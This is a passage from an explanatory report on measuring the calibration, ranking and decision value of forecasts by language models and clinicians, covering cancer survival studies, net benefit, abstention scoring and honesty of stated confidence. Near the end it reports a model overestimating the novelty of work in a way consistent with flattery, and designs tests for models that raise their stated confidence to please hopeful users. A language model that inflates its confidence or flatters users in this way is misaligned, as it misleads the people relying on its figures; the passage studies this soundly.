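| Lung, Providence | 62% | 4.70 | 4.32 |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 74% | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| Colorectal, Providence | 38% | 7.71 | 6.54 |

The model's errors were often close to the forest's, but censoring makes them hard to interpret. For patients who were still alive, the researchers estimated a date of death from a Kaplan–Meier curve, up to 30 years ahead. In the prostate group, about two-thirds of the "actual" survival times were such estimates. The model's own estimates could not exceed ten years, so if the researchers assigned a patient 18 years, the model would be at least eight years too short. The figures for breast cancer in Providence are the least informative, because only 16% of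 those patients had died.

GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than the forest at ranking patients. Its c-index, a version of the c-statistic based on which of two patients died first, was lower for every cancer in both datasets. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its c-index was 0.75 and the forest's was 0.82, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had the smaller error in years.

The researchers also tested D-calibration. If predicted survival curves are right, about a tenth of patients should die while their predicted chance of survival is between 100% and 90%, another tenth between 90% and 80%, and so on. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test for all five cancers in both datasets. The forests passed for all five in MSK-CHORD but only for pancreatic cancer in Providence. According to the paper's discussion section, the model passed for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence, but the results section and the table of p-values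 both show that it failed. With thousands of patients, the test can detect very small errors, and a p-value doesn't show how large they are.

The survival curves show the direction of the errors more clearly. The model's average curve was close to actual survival for about the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence. After that, it tended to be too low. The ten-year limit on the model's predictions doesn't explain this, because the comparison stays within those ten years.

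Survival time also starts at different points in the two datasets, at the genetic test of the tumour in MSK-CHORD and at the first drug treatment in Providence. Some of the genetic results in the Providence descriptions came from up to six months after that treatment began, so a doctor making the prediction at the start couldn't have known them. However, the Providence records are private, so the model can't have memorised them, and it performed about as well relative to the forests there as in MSK-CHORD.

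A smaller study found an error in the opposite direction. Atalah and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Derived Survival Estimates Against Real-World Outcomes*, used a language model to predict survival for 146 patients with an advanced form of small cell lung cancer. The median prediction was 13.2 months, longer than the median survival of 11.0 months. Neither study included oncologists' predictions for the same patients, so the two studies don't show whether language models are more or less optimistic than doctors.

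### Horizons and revised estimates

In the Microsoft study, the errors of both methods grew with the length of the forecast. This is partly unavoidable because every survival curve starts at 100%, so even a poor forecaster is nearly right about the first few weeks. Researchers should therefore compare a forecaster with a null model at each horizon separately, as in the recalculated skill values for PiPS2. They should also score a language model's forecasts for one month, three months and a year separately.

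Forecasters may also revise their estimates as a case develops. A doctor may give a patient a 60% chance of surviving the month and lower it to 30% after an infection. Researchers should record each estimate with its date and score it against what happened afterwards. If they keep only the last estimate before death, the doctor will look more accurate than the earlier estimates were. Later estimates exist only for patients who are still alive, so a test of day-30 estimates should include everyone alive on day 30 and nobody else.

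Revisions can be used to check a forecaster's estimates without knowing the outcomes. If the estimates are sound, upward and downward revisions should balance on average. Suppose a coding model gives itself a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, then runs some tests. If its estimate rises to 95% on half the tasks and falls to 45% on the rest, the average is still 70%. If the estimates become 95% and 75% instead, the average rises to 85%, so either the first estimates were too low or the later ones are too high.

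### Predictions that change the outcome

A prognosis can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 intensive care patients would each have a 40% chance of survival with full treatment, but a doctor estimates 10%. Because of this estimate, the hospital withdraws treatment from 80 patients, and they all die. Eight of the other 20 survive. Overall survival is 8%, so the doctor's 10% looks well calibrated, although it was 30 points too low for patients who received full treatment. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that predictions from language models could similarly lead doctors or insurers to deny care.

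A prediction can also prevent the outcome. If a doctor warns that a patient is likely to die of an infection, and the warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the estimate looks too pessimistic.

A language model's stated confidence can also affect the outcome if a user acts on it. If a coding model gives its solution only a 40% chance of working and the user repairs the code before running it, the final program may work. Researchers should grade the version that the model rated, not the repaired one. For forecasts, they can hide the predictions until the test is over from everyone who could act on them. If that isn't possible, they should at least record what people did in response.

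Even a complete record doesn't show what would have happened without the prediction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to test AI systems on such questions using Freeciv, a strategy game. The institute is using a game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes, which is impossible with a patient.

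### Following up answers in use

Once a model is in use, there is often no answer key, and people have time to check only some of its output. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with the treatment records of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers divide cancer treatment into numbered stages called lines of therapy. At each change of treatment, GPT-5 mini decided whether a new line had begun and rated from 0 to 10 how likely a clinician was to agree. It made 56 errors in 780 decisions.

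The alternative was to estimate the chance of error from clinicians' reviews of similar decisions:

Chance of error = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat that kind of change. If π is 10% and clinicians have overturned three of six similar decisions, the estimate is 3.4 / 10, or 34%. As reviews accumulate, the starting estimate matters less.

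For both methods, Oni and colleagues multiplied the figures for a patient's decisions to get the probability that the whole record was right. The ECE was 0.278 for the model's own confidence and 0.058 for the alternative, and the Brier scores were 0.195 and 0.093. The model's combined figures were too low on average, which is unusual. The multiplication may be partly responsible, since the model never gave a figure for the whole record. If it rates each of six decisions 9 out of 10, the product is only 53%. Because the model rates in whole numbers from 0 to 10, it can't give anything between 90% and 100%, while the alternative can give a routine decision 99%.

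The study was a simulation, because clinicians had already judged every record for an earlier project, without seeing the model's answers. In real use, a clinician who sees the model's decision first might agree with it too readily, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Sending the most doubtful records to clinicians first corrects errors efficiently. To reduce the share of patients with an uncorrected error to 5%, clinicians had to review 45% of patients when the alternative method was used to choose them, 62% when the model's confidence was used, and 82% when patients were chosen at random. But the reviewed records are a poor sample for measuring the model's accuracy or calibration.

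Suppose a model marks 800 answers "95%" and 200 answers "60%", and people review only the second group. They find that 120 of the 200 are right, so "60%" is accurate. If only 640 of the other 800 are right, the model is overconfident by 15 points on most of its answers, but the reviewers don't discover this. They also miss 160 errors, twice as many as they find. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which arises when only patients with a suspicious test result get the examination that would settle the diagnosis. Reviewing a random sample of the confident answers too would reveal the overconfidence. A random 100 of the 800 would contain about 20 errors, compared with the five expected at 95% accuracy.

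### How many cases a study needs

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. For the observed accuracy to fall within 2 percentage points of this in 95% of samples, a researcher needs about 1,540 independent questions:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540

With 200 questions, the size of ConfidenceBench, the margin is about 5.5 points.

Estimating a calibration slope takes more questions because the slope depends on the difference in accuracy between answers with high and low confidence. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated and states 70% on half of the 1,540 questions and 90% on the rest. The estimated slope will usually be between 0.8 and 1.2. If the model states 75% and 85% instead, the range is about 0.6 to 1.4, because the same random errors in accuracy are larger relative to the difference in confidence. Narrowing that range to between 0.8 and 1.2 would take about 6,300 questions.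 The rule of thumb of 100 right and 100 wrong answers is therefore a minimum, and following it gives only a rough estimate of the slope when a model's confidence varies little.

These calculations assume independent cases. Ten responses to one question are not independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent cases that a sample is worth:

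Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If a researcher asks 154 questions ten times each and ρ is 0.8, the 1,540 responses provide only as much information as about 188 independent questions. The margin of error is then 5.7 points instead of 2.

Patients of the same doctor are similar in this way, because a doctor who is too optimistic about one patient may be too optimistic about the next. In the Rotterdam study, eight surgeons made 176 of the 191 predictions, an average of 22 each. Even if ρ were only 0.05, those 176 predictions would carry about as much information as 86 independent ones.

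Oni and colleagues' calibration figures come from 66,500 data points, but these cover only 136 patients, each counted many times. The researchers drew 100 overlapping samples of 100 patients and scored the unreviewed patients after every round. Any two samples would share about 74 patients on average. The 95% interval of 43.5% to 45.7% for the share of patients that clinicians had to review reflects variation between these samples. The share would probably vary much more between new groups of patients.

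Forecasting questions can depend on each other even when they look different. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each about whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster's predictions are more useful but look poorly calibrated, because 20% of the "10%" forecasts came true. All 100 questions are settled by a single outcome, so they can't show whether either forecaster is calibrated. Many questions about US policy in 2025 similarly depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A model that assumed one candidate would win had a good chance of ranking first on a benchmark made of such questions, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

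## When to answer and when to abstain

A stated confidence of 85% is useful only if it helps someone decide what to do. Suppose a user can either rely on a model's answer or look the fact up. Relying on a right answer saves 10 minutes, and relying on a wrong one wastes 40 minutes. If the chance that the answer is right is p, relying on it saves 10p − 40(1 − p) minutes on average, which is positive when p is above 0.8. This user would rely on the answer at a stated confidence of 85% or 99%, and look the fact up at 75%.

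Knowing a model's calibration and how well it ranks cases isn't enough to decide when it should answer and when it should abstain. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One ranks men better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but is somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor who knows only this can't tell which model would lead to better biopsy decisions.

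### Net benefit

The break-even probability is the threshold, t. For the user above it is 40 / (40 + 10), or 0.8. To turn it into a score, count a right action as 1 point and a wrong one as a loss of L points. At the threshold, acting gains nothing on average, so t × 1 − (1 − t) × L = 0, and L = t / (1 − t). Adding up the points and dividing by the number of cases n gives net benefit:

Net benefit = (right actions / n) − (wrong actions / n) × t / (1 − t)

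In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a method based on this score. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method that was more informative about clinical value than calibration or discrimination, but easier to use than a full analysis of costs and benefits.

In medicine, acting usually means treating every patient whose predicted risk is at least t. Treating someone who has the disease is a right action, and treating someone who doesn't is a wrong one. With a threshold of 20%, L is 0.25, so the benefit of one necessary treatment equals the harm of four unnecessary ones. For a language model, acting means that the model gives an answer or that someone relies on it. A decision curve plots net benefit against t and compares the model with two policies, acting on every case and acting on none, the second of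 which always has a net benefit of 0.

### The same rule in AI evaluation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t / (1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. The average score per question is exactly the net benefit of the answers the model chose to give. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

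A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), rewards abstention instead, giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This creates the same incentives, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives back the original points. Kalai and colleagues trace penalties for errors to Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject a case. They don't mention decision curves, so the two fields seem to have reached the same formula separately.

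Ordinary accuracy is net benefit at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, so a model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show the effect of such scoring with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Net benefit at t = 0.5 |
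|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini has the higher net benefit at any threshold above about 8%. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's apparent disadvantage came from its willingness to abstain.

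The two fields apply the threshold differently. A medical statistician applies it to probabilities that a forecaster has already given, so one set of predictions is enough for a whole decision curve. In the AI version, researchers tell the model the threshold and the model decides whether to answer, so they must ask every question again for each threshold. The result then depends on how well the model follows the rule as well as on how well it judges its chances of being correct. Researchers could separate the two by also collecting stated confidence and applying the threshold themselves. If applying the threshold this way scores much higher than the model's own choices, the model's stated confidence is useful but the model isn't acting on it.

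### What miscalibration costs

Model A from the earlier sections always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Model B states 95% confidence on 600 answers, of which 90% are right, and 75% on another 400, of which 40% are right. Recalibration changes Model B's stated 95% to 90% and its 75% to 40%.

At t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points. Model A abstains on everything and scores 0. Model B answers only the 600 questions on which it states 95% confidence, and scores 0.54 − 0.06 × 4 = 0.30. Answering everything would score 0.70 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50. The same calculation at other thresholds gives this table.

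| Threshold | Answer everything | Model A | Model B | Model B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.92 | −2.75 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |

Miscalibration lowers Model B's score by 0.40 points per question at a threshold of 0.7, but has no effect on it at 0.3 or 0.8. At 0.7, B gives all its answers because its stated confidence is 75% even for the weaker ones. Only 40% of those weaker answers are right, and each wrong one loses 2.33 points. At 0.8, B withholds them whether or not the 75% is corrected.

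An error in a stated percentage changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the stated figure and the true one. Model B's errors therefore affect decisions only at thresholds from 40% to 75% and from 90% to 95%. ECE does not depend on the threshold, so B's ECE is 0.17 however much a user loses from the errors. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* makes a similar point about medicine, where miscalibration matters most for patients whose risk is close to the treatment threshold.

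### Does calibration prevent harm?

Van Calster and colleagues proved that moderate calibration (80% of the answers marked 80% are right, and so on) prevents harmful decisions. They defined "harmful" narrowly. A model is harmful at a threshold if its net benefit is lower than that of treating every patient or treating none, in which case a doctor would do better to ignore it.

A formula from Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, makes the result easy to see. If s is the share of questions the model answers, then:

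Net benefit = s / (1 − t) × (share of given answers that are right − t)

So a model that withholds some answers does better than abstaining on everything exactly when the share of its given answers that are right is above t. Hoessly also shows that it does better than answering everything exactly when the share of withheld answers that would have been right is below t. A moderately calibrated model meets both conditions. It answers only when its stated confidence is at least t, and its stated confidence matches how often it is right on average, so at least a share t of its given answers are right. By the same reasoning, less than a share t of the withheld answers would have been right. This holds on average over many questions, and a small test can still show harm by chance.

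Weak calibration gives no such protection. The weakly calibrated model in an earlier example stated 50%, 75% and 90% on 100 questions each and got 55, 65 and 95 right. At t = 0.52, it withholds its "50%" answers, although 55% of them are right. It scores 0.39, but answering everything would score 0.41.

Hoessly points out that moderate calibration is sufficient but not necessary. Model B isn't calibrated, yet at t = 0.8 it beats both simple policies. Moderate calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Model A is perfectly calibrated but never beats the better of the two policies, because its confidence is always 70%, so at any given threshold a user accepts either every answer or none.

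More detailed information can also improve decisions that are already harmless. Suppose a model states 65% confidence on each of 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and gets 80 of the history questions and 50 of the chemistry questions right. It is moderately calibrated, but at t = 0.7 it abstains on everything and scores 0. If it stated 80% for history and 50% for chemistry, it would answer only the history questions and score 0.17.

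Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this definition of harm is too narrow. Their example is a miscalibrated risk model that beats both simple policies but would do substantially better after recalibration, and they consider that harmful too. Model B at t = 0.7 supports their view. It scores 0, no worse than either simple policy, so it is not harmful under the definition, but recalibration would raise its score to 0.40. Researchers should therefore report the gain from recalibration as well as the comparison with the two policies.

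### Clinicians who say they are unsure

Few prognosis studies let clinicians abstain. In one that did, *Specialist palliative medicine physicians and nurses accuracy at predicting imminent death*, White, Reid and colleagues (2020) asked doctors and nurses whether each patient would die within 72 hours, and accepted "I don't know" or "uncertain" as an answer. The patients were in a London hospice and a London hospital, and their palliative care teams expected all of them to die within two weeks. Of the 49 patients, 23 died within 72 hours.

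Nurses were unsure in 5 of 37 cases and doctors in 3 of 46. The paper counts these as failures, as most AI benchmarks do, in its headline accuracy figures of 73% for nurses and 65% for doctors. When they made a definite prediction, nurses were right in 27 of 32 cases (84%) and doctors in 30 of 43 (70%). (The paper's table has one fewer correct prediction by doctors than its text.) At t = 0.8, nurses would score (27 − 5 × 4) / 37 = 0.19 and doctors would score (30 − 13 × 4) / 46 = −0.48.

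These scores are based on very few cases, and the two professions did not assess all the same patients. On the 27 patients for whom both gave a definite prediction, nurses were right 22 times and doctors 17. The difference in their c-statistics could be due to chance. The scores also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although calling a family to the bedside too early is different from failing to call them in time. An analysis of whether to call the family would count only predictions of death as actions. The nurses made 15 such predictions, and 12 were right.

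The clinicians may have abstained more often than the figures suggest. The researchers recorded nothing when a clinician was unable or unwilling to make a prediction, and 12 of the 49 patients have no prediction from a nurse. Answering "unsure" therefore lowered the nurses' accuracy, but giving no answer did not affect it.

### Frontier models under a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four models that were then at or near the frontier. They asked each question with no scoring rule, and again with scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

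| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with the check | Score, penalty of 1 stated | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its penalised score. A company choosing by accuracy would reject the version with the check, even though it makes fewer errors.

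The four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, unlike the small open models that Moon tested, which hardly responded to a stated threshold. But the four models still did not abstain enough. Without the check, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. By Hoessly's formula, a negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the rule made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right.

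This result looks somewhat worse than it is because SimpleQA selected questions that earlier models missed, and about 3% of its questions have errors. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly would score only 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70 at a penalty of 9, and −2 at a penalty of 99. Benchmarks with high penalties therefore need unusually accurate answer keys.

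### Accuracy–rejection curves

An accuracy–rejection curve is designed for users who have a fixed amount of time for checking answers instead of a threshold. The researcher removes the answers with the lowest confidence first and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share removed. Model B's accuracy is 70% with nothing removed and 90% with the 400 "75%" answers removed. The curve depends only on how confidence orders the answers, so recalibration doesn't change it, and it can't show that B's "75%" answers are correct much less than 75% of the time.

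The curve becomes ambiguous when many answers have the same confidence. If the user removes only 200 of Model B's 400 "75%" answers, the accuracy of the rest depends on which 200. Researchers fill the gap in different ways:

- Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at 70% until all 400 are gone.
- Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two known points, which gives 80%.
- Removing 200 of the 400 at random would give 77.5% on average.

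Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. If accuracy stays at 90% after the first 400 answers are removed, Model B's area is 0.82 with stepwise interpolation and 0.86 with linear interpolation. A method with finely graded confidence and an area of 0.84 would therefore rank above Model B with stepwise interpolation but below it with linear interpolation.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared several confidence signals on four datasets and two models. On one dataset, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Agreement between repeated answers, which also takes few values, ranked best under one of two interpolation rules and worst under the other.

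Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation. It suits a user who sets a threshold, because no threshold can separate answers with the same confidence. But it understates the benefit for someone who has time to check exactly 200 answers, and random removal is more realistic in that case. A better solution is to make the confidence less coarse, which they did by weighting the digits a model might state by their token probabilities. If a model had a 60% chance of writing 95 and a 40% chance of writing 85, its confidence would become 91. Under stepwise interpolation, this method had the best area of those they tested, 2.3 points above ordinary stated confidence, and it needed no extra computation. It works only if the researcher can see the token probabilities.

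### Whose threshold?

People who use the same model can have very different thresholds. Someone settling a bet may accept an answer that is 55% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want 99%. The threshold can change which model ranks higher. Model B does better than Model A at t = 0.8 but worse at t = 0.92, where B still gives its "95%" answers even though only 90% of them are right.

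*Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, but argues that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the prompt states it. Hoessly warns that net benefit is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects real harms and benefits. These positions are compatible because an arbitrary threshold can test whether a model adjusts to the stakes, while a hospital choosing a model needs the threshold for its own decisions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also concedes that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may not do so in ordinary conversation.

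It makes more sense to plot net benefit over the range of thresholds that real users might have, with error bars, than to avoid choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses the area under the whole decision curve, on the condition that every predicted risk stays below some limit under 100%. But language models often state 100%. If a model marks every answer 100% and gets 99% of them right, its net benefit is 0 at t = 0.99 and about −9 at t = 0.999, and the area under its curve is infinitely negative. The error bars will be wide at high thresholds. On a test with 200 questions, one more wrong answer in place of a right one lowers net benefit by 0.05 at t = 0.9.

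Long answers are harder to score. A biography may contain forty correct statements and two false ones, one trivial and one libellous. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* would count the whole text as an error, but acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural and that its scoring ignores how serious each mistake is. A model can also express doubt without abstaining, by leaving out a detail or asking a question. Multistep work is difficult for similar reasons. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies of medical AI systems that plan, use tools and revise their work, and found that most evaluations still emphasise measures such as accuracy and AUROC. A single threshold for the final answer would not show whether the system should have stopped to ask a doctor at an earlier step.

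Net benefit works best when each answer is clearly right or wrong, someone must decide whether to rely on it, and the harm from each of the two possible mistakes is roughly known. The myeloma records that Oni and colleagues studied nearly meet these conditions. Each decision about whether a new line of therapy has begun is either accepted or sent to a clinician. If a review takes 5 minutes and an uncorrected error later adds 95 minutes of work, accepting a right decision saves 5 minutes and accepting a wrong one loses 90, so the confidence threshold for accepting a decision is 90 / 95, or about 95%. On GPT-5 mini's scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, only a 10 would meet that threshold.

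## Honesty: what is believed and what is said

The scores in the earlier sections assume that forecasters believe the figures they give. Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, tested whether this holds for doctors. They interviewed the doctors of 326 cancer patients who entered Chicago hospices, as part of the 1996 project that found that predictions were 5.3 times too long on average.

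Each doctor first gave the interviewer a best estimate of how long the patient had to live. About two minutes and twenty questions later, the interviewer asked what the doctor would tell the patient or family if they insisted on an estimate. Lamont and Christakis call the first answer the formulated prognosis and the second the communicated prognosis. Doctors gave a formulated prognosis for 300 patients.

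| What the doctor would tell the patient | Patients | Doctor's own estimate (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| The same estimate | 111 (37%) | 117 days |
| No estimate | 68 (22.7%) | 92 days |
| A longer estimate | 85 (28.3%) | 81 days |
| A shorter estimate | 36 (12%) | 128 days |

Doctors would have given 40.3% of the patients a different estimate from the one they believed, and 70% of those estimates were longer. The median increase was 31 days, and 21 patients had an increase of at least 60 days. The median reduction was 19 days.

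The second question was hypothetical, so the answers may not match what doctors say at the bedside. Some doctors may also have forgotten their first answer, although the interviewer would repeat it if asked. Forgetting could explain part of the pattern in the last column, because a doctor making a new rough guess would tend to follow a short first guess with a longer one and a long first guess with a shorter one. But forgetting alone should produce about as many reductions as increases. Even if it accounts for all 36 reductions and 36 of the increases, 49 patients remain whose doctors would have knowingly overstated their survival.

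### Sincere and knowing error

The median estimate was 75 days when doctors spoke to the interviewer and 90 days when they said what they would tell the patient. The median survival was 26 days. The communicated figure was thus about 3.5 times the actual survival, and this factor has two parts:

90 / 26 = (75 / 26) × (90 / 75) ≈ 2.9 × 1.2

The factor of 2.9 is sincere error, because the doctors apparently believed their estimates. They knowingly added the factor of 1.2. Because the factors multiply, a logarithmic scale is the natural way to compare them, and on that scale about 85% of the overstatement was sincere (1.06 / 1.24). Measured in days, the sincere part was 49 of 64, or 77%.

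The medians of 75 and 26 days are for all 300 patients, whereas the median of 90 days is for only the 232 who would have received an estimate. This difference in groups probably matters little, because the means in the table imply that the doctors' own estimates averaged about 106 days for the 232 patients and 102 days for all 300.

A more serious limitation is that the overall medians mix doctors who added nothing with doctors who added a lot. For the 85 patients who would have heard a longer estimate, doctors typically added 31 days to an average belief of 81. Treating the private estimates as "sincere" also assumes that doctors told the interviewer what they believed. Doctors who soften bad news for patients may soften it a little for an interviewer too, in which case the true belief was below 75 days.

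### Calibration and honesty

A researcher who had only the estimates the doctors communicated would see a large overestimate but could not tell how much of it the doctors believed. Similarly, a language model that states 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time may have misjudged its chances, or it may have represented them accurately but reported a higher figure. Better feedback on accuracy would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

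*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In an exercise where teams used the model for scientific planning, it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This finding is consistent with either a sincere misjudgement or a kind of flattery.

A test of honesty about uncertainty needs to separate three properties:

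- accurate belief, meaning that the forecaster's private probabilities match how often the events happen;
- faithful report, meaning that the figure the forecaster gives is the private one;
- willingness to report, meaning that the forecaster gives a figure when someone asks for it.

A model can report its confidence faithfully even if the figures it states are poorly calibrated. If it internally assigns a 90% probability to each of 100 answers being correct, states 90% each time, and gets 60 right, it is badly overconfident, but the stated figures match its internal ones.

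A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated without being honest. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 50% confident in each of another 100, and gets 90 and 50 of them right. If it states 70% for all 200, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 200 are right. But each stated figure differs from what the model believed, and the user can't tell from them which answers most need checking.

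### The same design for a language model

The Chicago design transfers fairly directly to forecasts that a model makes for a user. In a hypothetical study of grant applications, researchers first show the model each application in a neutral conversation and ask for the probability that it will be funded. In a separate conversation, a user presents the same application as their own, says how much they hope to get the money, and asks for the chance of success. Months later, the researchers find out which applications received funding.

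| Reply to the hopeful user | Applications | Private estimate | Figure given | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 120 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Withheld | 40 | 25% | none | 15% |
| Raised | 110 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Lowered | 30 | 60% | 50% | 50% |

In the 260 applications where the model gave the user a figure, it put the chance of funding at 45% on average, its private estimate averaged 38%, and 28% were funded. Of the total overstatement of about 17 percentage points, 10 were already in the private estimate and 7 appeared only in the reply. Probabilities can be subtracted this way without logarithms, and using the same 260 cases for all three averages avoids the mismatch in the Chicago medians. The 7-point average combines increases and decreases, since the model raised its figure by 20 points for 110 users and lowered it by 10 for another 30.

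The design needs a few precautions that the Chicago interviewers could not take. A model's figure varies between runs, so researchers should repeat the neutral question and count a reply as frank if it falls within that variation. The user's message must express a hope without adding evidence. "I really need this grant" is suitable, but "the committee loved my last proposal" is a reason to raise the estimate. Researchers can also add a second user who hopes the application fails, perhaps because a rival wrote it. If the model's figure rises for the first user and falls for the second, the users' hopes are influencing it. If it rises for both, something else in the wording is probably responsible.

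### What can stand for a model's belief

The difficult step is the private estimate. Researchers have three main candidates for it, and each has a weakness.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of what a model believes, because they don't rely on the model's own report. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), they separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in the four non-reasoning models tested, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. They worked less well in models that reason at length before answering, where stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran attributes this to the model's uncertainty being spread over its reasoning, so that the probability of the final token captures only a small part of it. Many companies also don't release token probabilities, and the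 probabilities depend on the text before the answer.

Agreement between repeated answers can be measured for any model. It is easily confused with the share of repeated answers that are correct, which Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, criticise as a stand-in for confidence. That share is zero both for a model that gives the same wrong date ten times and for one that gives ten different wrong dates, although the first seems to hold a firm false belief and the second is guessing. Agreement is high for the first and low for the second, but a model may repeat an answer out of habit rather than belief.

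Li and colleagues propose a combined measure that includes the spread of the wrong answers and how often the model abstains. With the usual setting, a model that always gives the same right answer scores 1, and one that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.25. The model may be equally convinced in both cases, and the measure needs the answer key to distinguish them, so it can't measure only the model's belief. It may still be a good training target, since models trained on it had lower calibration errors than those trained on the share of right answers.

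The third candidate is the model's answer to a neutral prompt, as in the grant example. This is the closest equivalent to the Chicago interview and has the same weakness, because the private estimate is itself a statement. A model that overstated its confidence in every conversation would therefore appear honest.

None of the three can be called the model's belief without qualification. A gap is more convincing if it appears with two of them rather than one.

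### What stated confidence reports

Kumaran's main experiment raises the further problem that stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. Eight models answered questions and then stated their confidence, without knowing that another task would follow. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". Averaged over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format, the AUROC of the earlier stated confidence was 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting whether the answer was right. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

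This gap alone is weak evidence, because a model that simply answered whenever its confidence was at least 70% would also show it. Its confidence would perfectly predict whether it answered, but would only imperfectly predict whether it was correct, since some answers marked 90% are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and tested the remainder in the four non-reasoning models. The remainder still predicted whether a model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for ratings on a scale of labels, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

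The internal activity of one model, Gemma 4 31B, is consistent with this. Right after the model produced an answer, that activity predicted whether it would later choose to answer or pass with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand behind an answer. This argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence, which is less certain for reasoning models. Unlike Gemma, the small Qwen2.5 models in the earlier section on prompts stated percentages that had almost no relationship with their choices to answer or pass.

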